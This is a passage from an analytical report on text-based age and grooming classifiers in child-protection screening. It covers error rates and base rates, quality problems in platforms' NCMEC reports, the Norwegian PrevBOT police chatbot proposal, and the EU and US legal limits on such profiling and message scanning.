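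However, the 56% depends heavily on the assumed numbers, and both of the filter's rates are invented. If the platform had 100 impostors instead of 1,000, precision would fall to 11%. With 1,000 impostors, precision would be 20% if the grooming filter passed 5% of the wrongly flagged children instead of 1%.

### When both filters make the same mistake

The calculation also assumes that the two filters make independent errors. But the 60,000 children the age classifier flagged are not typical. They may be older teenagers, or write more about relationships and sex, which could also set off the grooming filter. A false positive rate of 1% measured on ordinary children may therefore be too low for this group. If the grooming filter flagged 10% of them, moderators would receive 6,000 children's accounts and precision would drop to 11%.

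An age error could carry over into the risk score calculated by the grooming detection tool that Microsoft developed with companies including Roblox. According to Microsoft's *Detecting online child grooming for sexual purposes*, the tool bases the score on features that include sexual content, attempts at concealment and the perceived ages of the people talking. A plan to meet in person is an "imminent risk" if one of them is an adult pretending to be a child, but it is not a major concern in itself if both are children.

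If the age classifier mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult and passes that estimate to a grooming filter, a plan to meet a friend at the cinema could get the highest risk rating. The filter would then repeat the classifier's mistake instead of checking it. A platform could test for this problem by running the grooming filter on children whose ages the classifier had misjudged.

Among offenders, related errors can have a partly opposite effect. Those who write very little may escape both filters. The offenders the age classifier does catch may therefore be easier than average to detect, so the second filter could catch more than 80% of them.

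Educated Guesswork's *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a blog post about age checks, separates random errors from deterministic ones, which tend to recur when the same person takes the test again. If a platform screened everyone each month and the 600 false alarms were random, about 7,200 children would face a review at least once in a year. If they were deterministic, the same 600 children would face one every month. Deterministic errors affect fewer children but are worse for each of them, and the monthly error rate is the same in both cases.

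### Ranking the accounts in one investigation

The same software can be far more useful to a detective. Suppose a group chat has 20 members who all claim to be 14, and the police have good evidence that exactly one is an adult. The base rate is 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,001. With 94% accuracy on both groups, the software would have a 94% chance of flagging the adult and would wrongly flag about one child on average. Precision would be 45%.

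Even with the role-play's error rates, the classifier would be some help. It would flag the adult and about seven children, leaving about eight accounts to examine first.

Software can rank the 20 accounts by how adult their writing looks, and the detective can check account records from the top down without setting a threshold. If the adult comes fifth, the detective checks four other accounts first but still finds him. In mass screening, a platform would never look at an account that fell below the threshold.

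A ranking always puts someone first, though, so the police need other evidence that the group includes an adult impostor. If they are mistaken and there is none, the child with the most grown-up writing style will top the list.

### Reports that police could not use

Platforms rarely publish enough data to use the formula, but the organisations that receive their reports can see how many are useful. In March 2026 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) sent Senator Chuck Grassley a list of faults in reports from eight technology companies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), those companies submitted more than 17 million reports of suspected child exploitation in 2025, or 81% of all reports NCMEC received.

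One of NCMEC's complaints was that Meta had failed to address false positives from its "adult classifier", which looks for users who may be lying about their age. Meta (2026) replied that it reports a case to NCMEC if the classifier indicates, during an exploitation-related investigation, that a self-described adult is probably a minor.

Two adults may legally exchange sexual messages, but if the classifier mistakes one of them for a 15-year-old, the other looks like a child abuser.

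Police told Meta that its reports didn't adequately explain why it believed the user was a minor, so they couldn't get a court's permission to demand the account's records. They also had too few staff to make welfare checks on that information alone. In response, Meta added to its text-based reports an explanation of the technology, users' profile descriptions and at least 30 messages of conversation, in case the user had admitted their age. Since December 2025 it has also marked reports in which the classifier is the only sign that the user is a minor. These changes let police see how weak the evidence is, but they don't make the classifier more accurate, and Meta's reply gives no error rate for it.

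A report can also be correct but useless. Nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports in 2025 concerned online enticement or child sex trafficking, and NCMEC found that police couldn't pursue many of them. The Washington Times (2026) reported that investigators closed 28% of Facebook's reports and 36% of Instagram's because they lacked the information to open an investigation. Some of these may have described real offenders whom nobody could locate. Precision doesn't measure this, because a correct flag raises it whether or not anyone can act on the report.

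Snapchat's figures were worse. NCMEC found quality problems in more than 143,900 of Snapchat's enticement reports, and police said they could not act on over 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on. Police may be more likely to comment on bad reports than on good ones, so the 80% may not apply to the rest.

Roblox sent about 65,000 reports in 2025, and NCMEC complained that its reports about chats often failed to identify the child victim. Roblox (2026) denied in April that its reports had significant quality problems, but accepted that extra information without context could overload investigators. After a workshop with NCMEC that month, Roblox (2026) acknowledged in a second letter that some of the people it had listed as victims might have been bystanders. It had also changed its reporting threshold to reduce the "noise" of reports police couldn't act on. That should save investigators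 time, but a stricter threshold may hold back some real cases. Roblox didn't estimate how many.

The most extreme case involved images rather than grooming. Amazon submitted more than a million reports of suspected abuse material in 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*, Amazon later had people review them and found that 99.6% were false positives, leaving 4,376 confirmed cases. That is a precision of 0.4%, close to the 0.3% in the invented example, which might otherwise seem unrealistic.

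Meta said a coding error at NCMEC had sent lower-priority reports straight to the police units that investigate crimes against children. Fixing the error cut the number of reports without abuse images that reached those units by about 45%.

By August 2026, NCMEC was satisfied that all eight companies had significantly improved their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon had retracted its false positives and begun reviewing images it found on the public web before reporting them. NCMEC's assessment is more credible because it had made the original complaints. But the committee's summary doesn't give the share of reports that police can now use, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

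German police figures give a rough measure of how many reports pass a first check. *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), from Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), counts 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law. heise online's *Sexual abuse* adds that the BKA forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times. These figures cover every kind of report, and most were probably about images. The other 48% were not all software errors, because something can be reportable in the United States without being a crime in Germany.

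### What official accuracy figures measure

Companies that voluntarily scan private messages in the EU must report the results each year. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) compiles the figures from five companies for 2023 and 2024. Only Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported using software to detect grooming.

Yubo's moderators took no action in 20% of the cases its software flagged as grooming in 2023, and in 13% of those in 2024. The Commission also presents the 2024 result as an "accuracy rate" of 87%. By the definitions used here, this is precision, the share of flags that moderators confirmed. Because it covers only flagged cases, it can't show how many groomers the software missed.

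Yubo's 87% is well above the 56% in the worked example, perhaps because Yubo set a high threshold or because grooming is more common on an app for meeting new people than in the invented population. The 87% is also only as reliable as the moderators' decisions.

Appeals add little evidence about the error rate. In 2023, 1,159 EU users complained to Yubo about child-safety suspensions, and it restored about 50 accounts. In 2024, only 31 complained, and it restored none. Yubo identified only about 40% fewer child-abuse cases in 2024, so the drop in complaints probably reflects a change in procedure or counting more than better software.

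Meta's 2024 error rate of 0.12% isn't comparable with Yubo's 13%. Meta divided the number of items it restored after appeals by the number it had acted against, so a wrong decision that nobody appealed counts as correct. Yubo counted the flags its own moderators rejected, which is a more demanding test.

The Commission cites a 2025 review by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues that found machine-learning methods could detect grooming with 92% accuracy. That figure is the share of all predictions that were correct, so it can't be compared with Yubo's 87%.

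EU officials have also said that Microsoft's grooming tool is 88% accurate, but Microsoft's fact sheet gives no accuracy figure. The number is of little use until somebody establishes what it measures. If it is precision, 12 of every 100 flags are wrong. If it means that the tool is right about 88% of offenders and 88% of everyone else, the tool would flag 880 offenders and 120,000 children in the example, and more than 99% of its flags would be wrong.

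A rise in reports is also a poor measure of success. NCMEC received 7,691 grooming reports concerning the EU in 2022, 32,303 in 2023 and 106,069 in 2024. Meta attributes part of the increase in its own reports since 2024 to a new US reporting law, the REPORT Act. Better detection, more grooming and more false alarms could also have contributed, but the effect of each can't be determined from the totals.

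The Commission concluded that "the available data are insufficient" to determine whether the scanning is proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justify its effects on users' rights. But it found no sign that the scanning was disproportionate, and pointed to the thousands of children authorities had identified. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, objects that the Commission failed to link the scanning to convictions and that such poor data can't justify making it permanent.

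Breyer is right that a lack of evidence against scanning doesn't show that it works, though missing data doesn't show that it fails either. The Commission's argument is weak for grooming in particular, because most of its evidence concerns images, and success with images is no reason to trust a grooming detector. The most widely used tool for matching known abuse images has an estimated false-positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion. In a study for the European Parliament, EPRS (2023) judged that known images are detected accurately but that grooming detection is "of substantially lower accuracy".

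### What each mistake costs

When a child is wrongly flagged, the mildest result is that a stranger reads their private messages. The child may never find out, but those messages could reveal a first relationship, an illness or trouble at home. If the platform acts before anyone reviews the case, the child may also lose an account or a conversation with a friend. A report to the police is more serious, and a 14-year-old may have to explain flirtatious messages to an officer and a parent.

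An adult whom the system wrongly flags as an offender can lose their account and be suspected of one of the most stigmatised crimes. The error may be in the system's estimate of their partner's age rather than their own, as with Meta's classifier. To clear up the mistake, they might have to show the police intimate messages that were legal.

Investigators mainly lose time to false alarms. If a moderator needs ten minutes per account, reviewing the 60,940 accounts that the age classifier flags would take about 10,000 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing the 1,352 accounts left after the second filter would take about 225 hours. The delay also harms children, because an urgent case may be waiting behind thousands of false ones.

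Missing an offender can do far more damage than wrongly reviewing an innocent user, and often to more than one child. One of the men in Peersman's court files had 31 conversations. Missing him at the start would have left many children exposed, and they might have been less cautious if the platform had advertised its screening.

One way to weigh these costs is to compare the harm of a wrong flag, *c*, with the harm that a correct flag prevents, *m*. Reviewing flagged accounts does more good than harm if

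precision > *c* / (*c* + *m*).

If catching an offender prevents 50 times as much harm as a wrong review causes, precision has to exceed about 2% for screening to do more good than harm. The age classifier alone, at 1.5%, would be just below that threshold, while the two filters together would be well above it. If the ratio is 100 to 1, the required precision drops to about 1%, and the age classifier alone would be worth using.

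People who agree about the error rates can therefore still disagree about whether the screening is justified. The required precision also depends on what happens after a flag. A brief moderator review causes much less harm than a suspension or a police report, so a platform could reasonably review an account on evidence far too weak to justify a suspension or report.

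## Privacy, law and misuse

Reviewing an account, even briefly, requires someone to read its messages, and European law limits who may do that, with different limits for police and companies. The police would have to justify using PrevBOT, for example, a proposed chatbot that would estimate the age and gender of strangers in public chat rooms.

### How PrevBOT would work

*Conceptualizing an AI-based Police Robot for Preventing Online Child Sexual Exploitation* (Sunde and Sunde, 2021) describes PrevBOT (short for "crime preventive robot"), an idea from the Norwegian Police University College. The police would choose the chat rooms, and PrevBOT would join them as an ordinary user, without help from the companies that run them. It could read silently or chat, for instance under the profile of a 13-year-old girl.

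One model for PrevBOT was Sweetie, a computer-animated ten-year-old Filipino girl that the charity Terre des Hommes used against men who pay to abuse children by webcam. In ten weeks, researchers identified 1,000 potential offenders from 71 countries and gave the file on them to Europol, the EU's police agency. PrevBOT would add estimates of who was behind each alias.

PrevBOT would start by classifying the chat room. If it found sexualised talk and both adults and children, the police would treat the room as a "Problematic Space" and watch it more closely. PrevBOT would then look for "Problematic Persons". It would compare participants' writing with the old chats of convicted offenders, which is a form of authorship attribution. Among people who didn't match, it would look for sexualised conversations in which an adult seemed to be talking to a child, or an adult's apparent gender differed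 from the one on their profile.

The age estimate therefore counts twice, once against the room and once against the person. Take a room of 30 real teenagers and a classifier that mistakes 4% of children for adults, as Peersman's did on Netlog. If the errors are independent, the chance that it labels at least one of the 30 an adult is

1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.71.

Some sexual talk among the teenagers would then be enough to make the room a Problematic Space. If the mislabelled teenager had joined in, the same error would make that teenager a Problematic Person.

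When PrevBOT flags someone it has chatted with, an officer decides whether to send a warning. The warning could state that the police were on the other end, that contacting a child for sexual purposes is illegal, and that the police have logged the chat and IP address. It could also include information about treatment. Because some recipients will be innocent, Sunde and Sunde suggest adding a link for complaints.

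Their evidence that software can identify adults posing as children is weak. They report that Meyer's classifier, described earlier, perfectly separated these adults from real children, but the data set was very small and every impostor was a police officer. They note that the officers may have exaggerated the slang and misspellings. A detector trained on these chats might therefore work better on other police officers than on other adults posing as children.

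The evidence on grooming language is somewhat better. In 2019 Bendiksen tested a classifier on real chats from Norwegian criminal investigations, and it was 89% accurate. Sunde and Sunde argue that PrevBOT would need real chats like these, in the language of the country using it, because no real children took part in the Perverted Justice chats.

PrevBOT would also lose access to many conversations just as they became dangerous, because it would monitor only public rooms and offenders often ask a child to move to a private channel.

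Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, later examined the project, which was still at the concept stage, and describes its conclusions in *The Norwegian Police University College*. Its non-binding guidance was that the college could lawfully research the tool using chat logs from criminal cases. Datatilsynet left open whether the police could lawfully use the result, and warned that permission for the research might be of little use if they couldn't.

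### Police powers without a suspect

Sunde and Sunde (2022) examine PrevBOT's legal problems in the second part of their work, and the first part lists these as data protection, privacy and fair trial. *AI-based Law Enforcement Online*, a separate article by one of the two (Sunde, 2022), applies much the same questions to the EU's draft AI Act. It starts from the fact that an officer in a park can see that a 40-year-old man is talking to a child, while an officer in a chat room sees only a profile and some text. Software that estimates age would therefore give the online officer information that police already have offline.

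The comparison with policing a park is a good argument for giving the police some kind of tool. But software that infers age from text is more likely than an officer in a park to mistake a 14-year-old for a 40-year-old man, and it records what everybody says, which the officer does not.

Norwegian police need "reasonable ground" to open a criminal investigation, and PrevBOT would mostly work before they have it. Lovdata's *Police Databases Act* (2010), an English text of the Norwegian law, lists preventive work among the purposes for which police handle data, so the lack of a suspect doesn't automatically rule the tool out. But Sunde acknowledges that PrevBOT would have to process the messages of everyone in a chat room to find individuals.

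Sunde relies on context to address the lack of individual suspicion. An estimate that a writer is an adult doesn't predict a crime, and it becomes relevant only when the police have already found that the chat room is risky and the person has tried to contact children. People who have served their sentences have the same right as anyone else to be left alone, so the police should also establish that a room is risky before checking whether anyone with an old conviction is in it. Requiring this order restricts the police, but only weakly if a few errors in estimating age can make an ordinary room look risky.

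The EU directive on police data generally forbids basing decisions that seriously affect a person solely on automated processing. Sunde thinks a police warning may be such a decision, and so may opening an investigation because someone's writing matches a convict's. An officer would therefore have to make the decision, using other information as well. The draft AI Act also required two people to confirm a match with a known person. Sunde objected that neither had to be an expert, even though other people may share features that look unique to one writer.

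The European Court of Human Rights ruled by six to one that an undercover operation against grooming did not violate the right to a fair trial, although it began without a named suspect, Courthouse News reports. The dissenting judge, Canòlic Mingorance Cairat, thought the police had gone on a fishing expedition because some users of certain websites were chatting about sex with minors. Judge Darian Pavli agreed with the result but worried that the ruling allowed stings without prior suspicion of a specific person, provided they took place in a narrowly defined online space.

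The ruling helps the version of PrevBOT that poses as a child more than the version that silently estimates everyone's age, because a fair trial for the man who approaches a decoy does not protect the privacy of the other people in the chat room.

Sunde goes too far in concluding that the police could use PrevBOT in a targeted way without encroaching on citizens' fundamental rights. Analysing teenagers' sexual conversations interferes with their privacy, even in a public room. Whether that interference is proportionate depends on how many offenders the tool would find and how many children it would flag, and nobody has measured either.

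### Whether writing style is biometric

The EU definitions of biometric data cover behaviour as well as faces and fingerprints. If author profiling counts as biometric, stricter rules can apply.

Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, personal data are biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. An estimate that a writer is an adult man is therefore not biometric data, though a stored "linguistic fingerprint" of a particular offender might be if it could identify that person.

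The draft AI Act used the same definition, including the condition about unique identification. Sunde pointed out that this definition made little sense for software that only sorts people into categories, and concluded that PrevBOT's age and gender estimates were "possibly" a form of biometric categorisation. The final Act of 2024 dropped the condition, which removes that difficulty. It is still unclear whether a person's choice of words counts as a behavioural characteristic under the Act.

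The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's prohibitions treat software that infers emotions from written text as non-biometric, and software that infers them from typing rhythm as biometric. By the same reasoning, a classifier that uses only the text would fall outside the biometric rules, while one that records keystrokes, like AiBA's original design, would be covered by them. This is the more likely reading, but it isn't settled, because the guidelines concern emotions rather than age and don't bind the courts.

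The Act's ban on biometric categorisation would not apply even to a biometric estimate of age or gender, because it covers only inferences about race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation.

The ban on crime prediction is a bigger obstacle for the police. When Sunde wrote, members of the European Parliament wanted to outlaw predictive policing altogether, which she feared might also outlaw PrevBOT. The final ban only prohibits predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. It allows software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. A sexual message to a child is such a fact, but an adult-sounding sentence on a 14-year-old's profile isn't. A tool that flagged sexual messages and used the age estimate to rank them would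 therefore be on much stronger legal ground than one that flagged people only for a mismatch between their writing and their stated age. The Act also classes police profiling during the detection or investigation of crimes as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

### What the GDPR requires of platforms

Data protection law applies to author profiling even if text isn't biometric data. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, which includes inferring age and gender from their writing. A platform needs a legal basis for profiling, must tell users about it, and may use only the data it needs.

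The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An automatic report to the police would very likely qualify. Adding a moderator may not avoid the restriction. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Flagging a user would likewise be an automated decision if the moderator approved nearly every flag.

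### The exception for scanning private messages

Private messages have extra protection under the ePrivacy Directive, which guarantees the confidentiality of communications. Since December 2020 its rules have covered messaging apps, so companies that wanted to keep scanning for child abuse needed an exception. In 2021 the EU created a temporary one that allowed, but didn't require, companies to scan for grooming as well as for abuse images.

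The 2021 rules partly overlapped with author profiling, because they limited grooming detection to objective risk factors such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. They also required a person to confirm suspected grooming before a company reported it to the police. They did not mention gender or false profiles.

The exception lapsed on 3 April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires*, Parliament had backed a shorter and narrower extension in March, but negotiations with the member states failed. Breyer reports in *Chat Control* that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap still said they would continue scanning. He is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the practice, and he regards this as a violation of the secrecy of communications.

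Parliament voted again on 9 July. Breyer (2026), in *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0*, counts 314 members against the measure and 276 in favour. The measure survived because rejection at this stage required an absolute majority of 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Parliament did exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

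EU governments accepted that change and two weeks later adopted the renewed exception, which is valid until 3 April 2028. As of December 2026, companies therefore again have a legal basis for voluntarily scanning unencrypted private messages for grooming. The exception does not cover services such as WhatsApp and Signal. Foo reports that the governments did not promise to accept the same exemption in permanent rules, and Council of the EU (2026) records France's "serious concern" about the amendment.

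### The dispute over a permanent law

The Commission proposed a permanent regulation in May 2022. It would have let authorities issue "detection orders" requiring a company to search its service for known abuse images, new abuse images or grooming.

In a joint opinion that July, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called in particular for the grooming part to be removed. They considered such scanning disproportionate because it was intrusive, relied on probabilities and made too many errors. The objection is at least as strong for age estimates from text, which add another probabilistic judgment.

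Vajda (2023), a former judge at the EU's Court of Justice, concluded in a legal opinion that the detection orders were likely unlawful. One reason was that the Commission had not justified removing the protection of end-to-end encryption or shown that doing so would be feasible and effective.

The argument has since moved from encryption to who may be scanned. In June 2026, the dispute was over whether services may voluntarily scan all users or must scan suspects (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). The two sides had still not agreed on a permanent law when they renewed the temporary one in July.

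The second model, which covers only suspects, suits author profiling much better, because a court that already had a child's complaint could order a company to examine just one account or a small group. But it would miss most offenders whose victims never complain, and these cases worry child-protection organisations most.

### The case for detection

Groups such as NCMEC and ECPAT, an international network against child sexual exploitation, argue that children often can't report abuse themselves. A child may be ashamed, afraid of the offender's threats or convinced that the relationship is real. Undark cites a 2021 survey of more than 2,600 young American adults in which about 16% said they had been abused online as minors.

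Waiting for a complaint also gives an offender time to reach more children. In 2019 a Norwegian court sentenced a 27-year-old man for abusing 270 children, most of them boys under 14, over two and a half years. Sunde and Sunde cite the judgment as an example of an offender who lied about age or gender. A system that had found him in his first month could have spared most of those children, even if it also raised many false alarms.

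After the privacy rules began to cover messaging apps in December 2020, Facebook switched off its detection in the EU. NCMEC's reports concerning the EU fell by 58% over the following 18 weeks. Abuse presumably didn't fall by half in that time, so investigators lost a source of leads. The figure covers reports of every kind, though, so it is weak evidence about grooming. When the exception was about to lapse again in March 2026, the Commission's spokesman Markus Lammert warned of a "major legal gap" in protecting children, according to AFP's *EU worries over 'legal gap' on online child sex abuse* (2026).

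Supporters of detection can also appeal to privacy law itself. In 1999 somebody placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy, and a man wrote to him asking to meet. Finland's confidentiality rules prevented the police from making the internet provider identify the advertiser. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the state had failed to protect the boy's right to private life. Children's privacy can therefore be an argument for detection as well as against it. But the boy's family had already complained about a specific advertisement, so the judgment gives stronger support for identifying a suspect than for scanning everyone to find one.

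### United States law

American providers must report apparent child exploitation to NCMEC when they learn of it, but federal law doesn't require them to search for it. The lack of a search requirement protects prosecutions as well as privacy, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and its agents, and a company that scans messages on its own initiative is usually acting privately. If Congress required the scanning, defendants could argue that the company had become the government's agent and needed a warrant.

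In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police should have obtained a warrant before opening email attachments that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. The case concerned images, but the same reasoning applied to text would make it risky for police to open a conversation based only on an automated age estimate.

Classifying writing style as biometric would make little difference in Illinois, which has the best-known American biometric privacy law, because that law expressly excludes writing samples.

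### A profile as a lead and as evidence

Even a correct profile rarely identifies an individual. "Adult man", for example, describes about two million people in Norway. False positives are also unavoidable. The estimate can help detectives decide whom to examine first, but it can't show that a particular suspect wrote the messages. PrevBOT's comparison with known offenders is more specific, but Sunde and Sunde still call its result an investigative lead and not evidence of identity.

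An American kidnapping case shows how a linguistic profile can work as a lead. The writer of the ransom note told the parents to leave money on the "devil strip", a term people around Akron, Ohio, use for the grass between the pavement and the road. The linguist Roger Shuy also suspected that the writer was educated and had misspelled easy words on purpose. The police had one educated man from Akron on their list of suspects, and he confessed. The profile was useful because the police already had that list, and only the confession established who had written the note. Region and education, which Shuy inferred, also leave more distinctive traces than age or gender.

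Language evidence in court usually compares a disputed text with the writing of named people. In 2008 a British jury convicted David Hodgson of murdering Jenny Nicholl. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard had testified that texts sent from her phone after she disappeared were closer to Hodgson's style than to hers. Both possible writers were known, and other evidence supported the attribution.

American judges have sometimes limited expert testimony about authorship. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey let an FBI expert point out similarities between threatening letters and the defendant's known writings, but barred the expert from telling the jury who had written the letters. An age or gender profile would be harder to admit as evidence, since the expert would have no sample of the defendant's writing to compare.

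Results from software also have to be explained. According to *AI and administration of criminal justice* (2023), whether and under what conditions statistical results from AI are admissible is an unsolved question. A defence lawyer would want to know the error rate on chats like the defendant's. For age deception, the best available estimate is based on 24 volunteers and 13 convicted men.

The evidence police find by following up an age estimate is usually better than the estimate itself. If an estimate prompts them to obtain account records, and the records lead to a man whose phone contains the conversation, prosecutors do not need to mention the estimate. The defence may still want to know about it, because an unlawful scan at the start could jeopardise the later evidence.

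### Reuse by advertisers and governments

In 2012 Twitter announced that it would let advertisers target users by gender, which it inferred from signals such as profile names and the accounts people followed. Twitter has also used safety data for advertising. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million after US authorities accused it of targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses it had requested for account security.

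Neither case involved a grooming detector, but the conduct was similar enough to make it reasonable to fear that a company will sell advertisers the age estimates it made for child protection. EU law reduces the incentive to sell minors' estimates, since platforms may not show advertising based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. It gives adults less protection.

Political surveillance of social media is documented too. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that Geofeedia, which analysed public posts, had marketed its service to US police as a way to monitor protests. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter then cut off its access to their data. Geofeedia relied mainly on location, so this case too shows what a customer might want from author profiling rather than a misuse of it.

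Pressure to expand PrevBOT's uses is already visible at the design stage. Datatilsynet warns that the project could drift from preventing abuse to gathering evidence against offenders, and recommends deciding early which uses would be unacceptable. Sunde and Sunde themselves suggest that the writer's native language might be a useful feature to add. It could help narrow down a suspect, but a police tool that sorts strangers by native language could also be used to single out immigrants, and an authoritarian government could adapt it for that purpose with very few changes.

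### Exposure of anonymous writers and LGBT users

In 2013 stylometry helped to unmask J. K. Rowling as the author of a crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. The *Sunday Times* had received a tip that she wrote it, and two academics compared the book with work by Rowling and other novelists. Rowling then admitted writing it. A tool that estimates only age and gender can't attribute a text to a named person as they did, but it could shorten the list of candidates. Suppose an anonymous complaint must have come from one of 40 employees, only three of whom are women under 25. An estimate that the writer is a woman under 25 would nearly identify her if it were correct, and would implicate the wrong people if it were not.

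Outing through data is also documented. In 2021 *The Pillar*, a Catholic news site, used commercially available phone location data to link a senior American priest to the gay dating app Grindr, and he resigned. Outing through a text-based gender check remains a fear, but it could happen even if the operator meant no harm. A list of users whose writing doesn't match their stated gender would include some transgender people, along with many others, and a leak or a police request could expose all of them.

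Data protection law offers some help. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation can count as specially protected data. A platform would therefore struggle to argue that a list of users' inferred orientations was harmless because nobody on it had stated their orientation. The ruling can't protect users in countries where homosexuality is a crime, or undo a leak.

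### Offenders looking for children

Offenders already search for children by what the children write. Sunde and Sunde cite research by Malesky (2007), who found that offenders seemed drawn to children and teenagers with sexual content in their profiles, screen names or messages. It is still only a fear that offenders will automate the search by using software to estimate which of thousands of users are children.

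In one respect, the technology favours offenders over platforms, because an offender could use a classifier that is far too inaccurate for a safety team. If he contacts an adult by mistake, he loses a few minutes, whereas a platform that wrongly flags a child harms someone it wanted to protect. With general-purpose language models, he also doesn't need to collect training data.

Offenders can often find children without inferring anyone's age, because many children give their age on their profiles and some games and chat rooms have mostly young users. Inference would mainly help them find children who have hidden their age or claimed to be older, some of them on an adult's advice, to protect themselves. A platform that stores estimated ages creates a more immediate risk, since a dishonest employee or a hacker could use the estimates to make a list of children.

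### Safeguards and their limits

Targeting would do the most to reduce harm. If the police examine one group chat after a complaint, they analyse 20 people instead of a million. But targeting works only if the first suspicion comes from a source other than the analysis itself, and PrevBOT's own age estimates would help to decide which rooms are risky. Similarly, a court that authorised scanning only of "suspects" would achieve little if a mismatch between someone's stated and estimated age or gender were enough to make them a suspect. Targeting based on complaints also leaves out the children who never tell anyone.

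Human review can stop a bad estimate from leading to a police report, but it doesn't undo the intrusion on privacy, because the reviewer has to read the conversation. The reviewer also can't check the age estimate from the text. In Peersman's role-play, all 24 adolescents mistook an adult for someone under 16.

An appeal lets an innocent person correct the record, and PrevBOT's complaint link is better than having no appeal. But the person has to know about the flag, and telling people also alerts offenders, who can open a new account and write more carefully. A 15-year-old may not want to complain to the police about a sexual conversation. They might also have to prove their age with an identity document, giving up more privacy to correct someone else's error.

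Deleting data limits leaks and reuse. If a system discarded the text and age estimate of every cleared user within days, nobody could later use them to build an advertising profile or a list of possible transgender users. Deletion wouldn't recall a report the platform had already sent, or necessarily remove what a model had learned from the text. It also destroys the cases an auditor needs to check whom the system wrongly flagged or missed. Keeping a small, separate sample from consenting people whose ages are known would ease the conflict between deletion and auditing.

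Auditors could measure error rates for girls and boys, second-language writers and transgender users, but police might resist publishing the results. Europol's *Assessing Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025) acknowledges that openness can invite countermeasures, but still says police must justify secrecy, and suggests oversight committees as one alternative to full disclosure. The Norwegian project hopes to use a Tsetlin machine, a learning method whose reasons should be easier to read than a neural network's. This would help a committee less than it seems, because a rule such as "short messages, no slang, therefore adult" is easy to understand but can still be wrong about a careful 14-year-old. To measure how often such rules are wrong, auditors would need chats by real children and by adults who had deceived them, and police and courts hold most of those under strict confidentiality.
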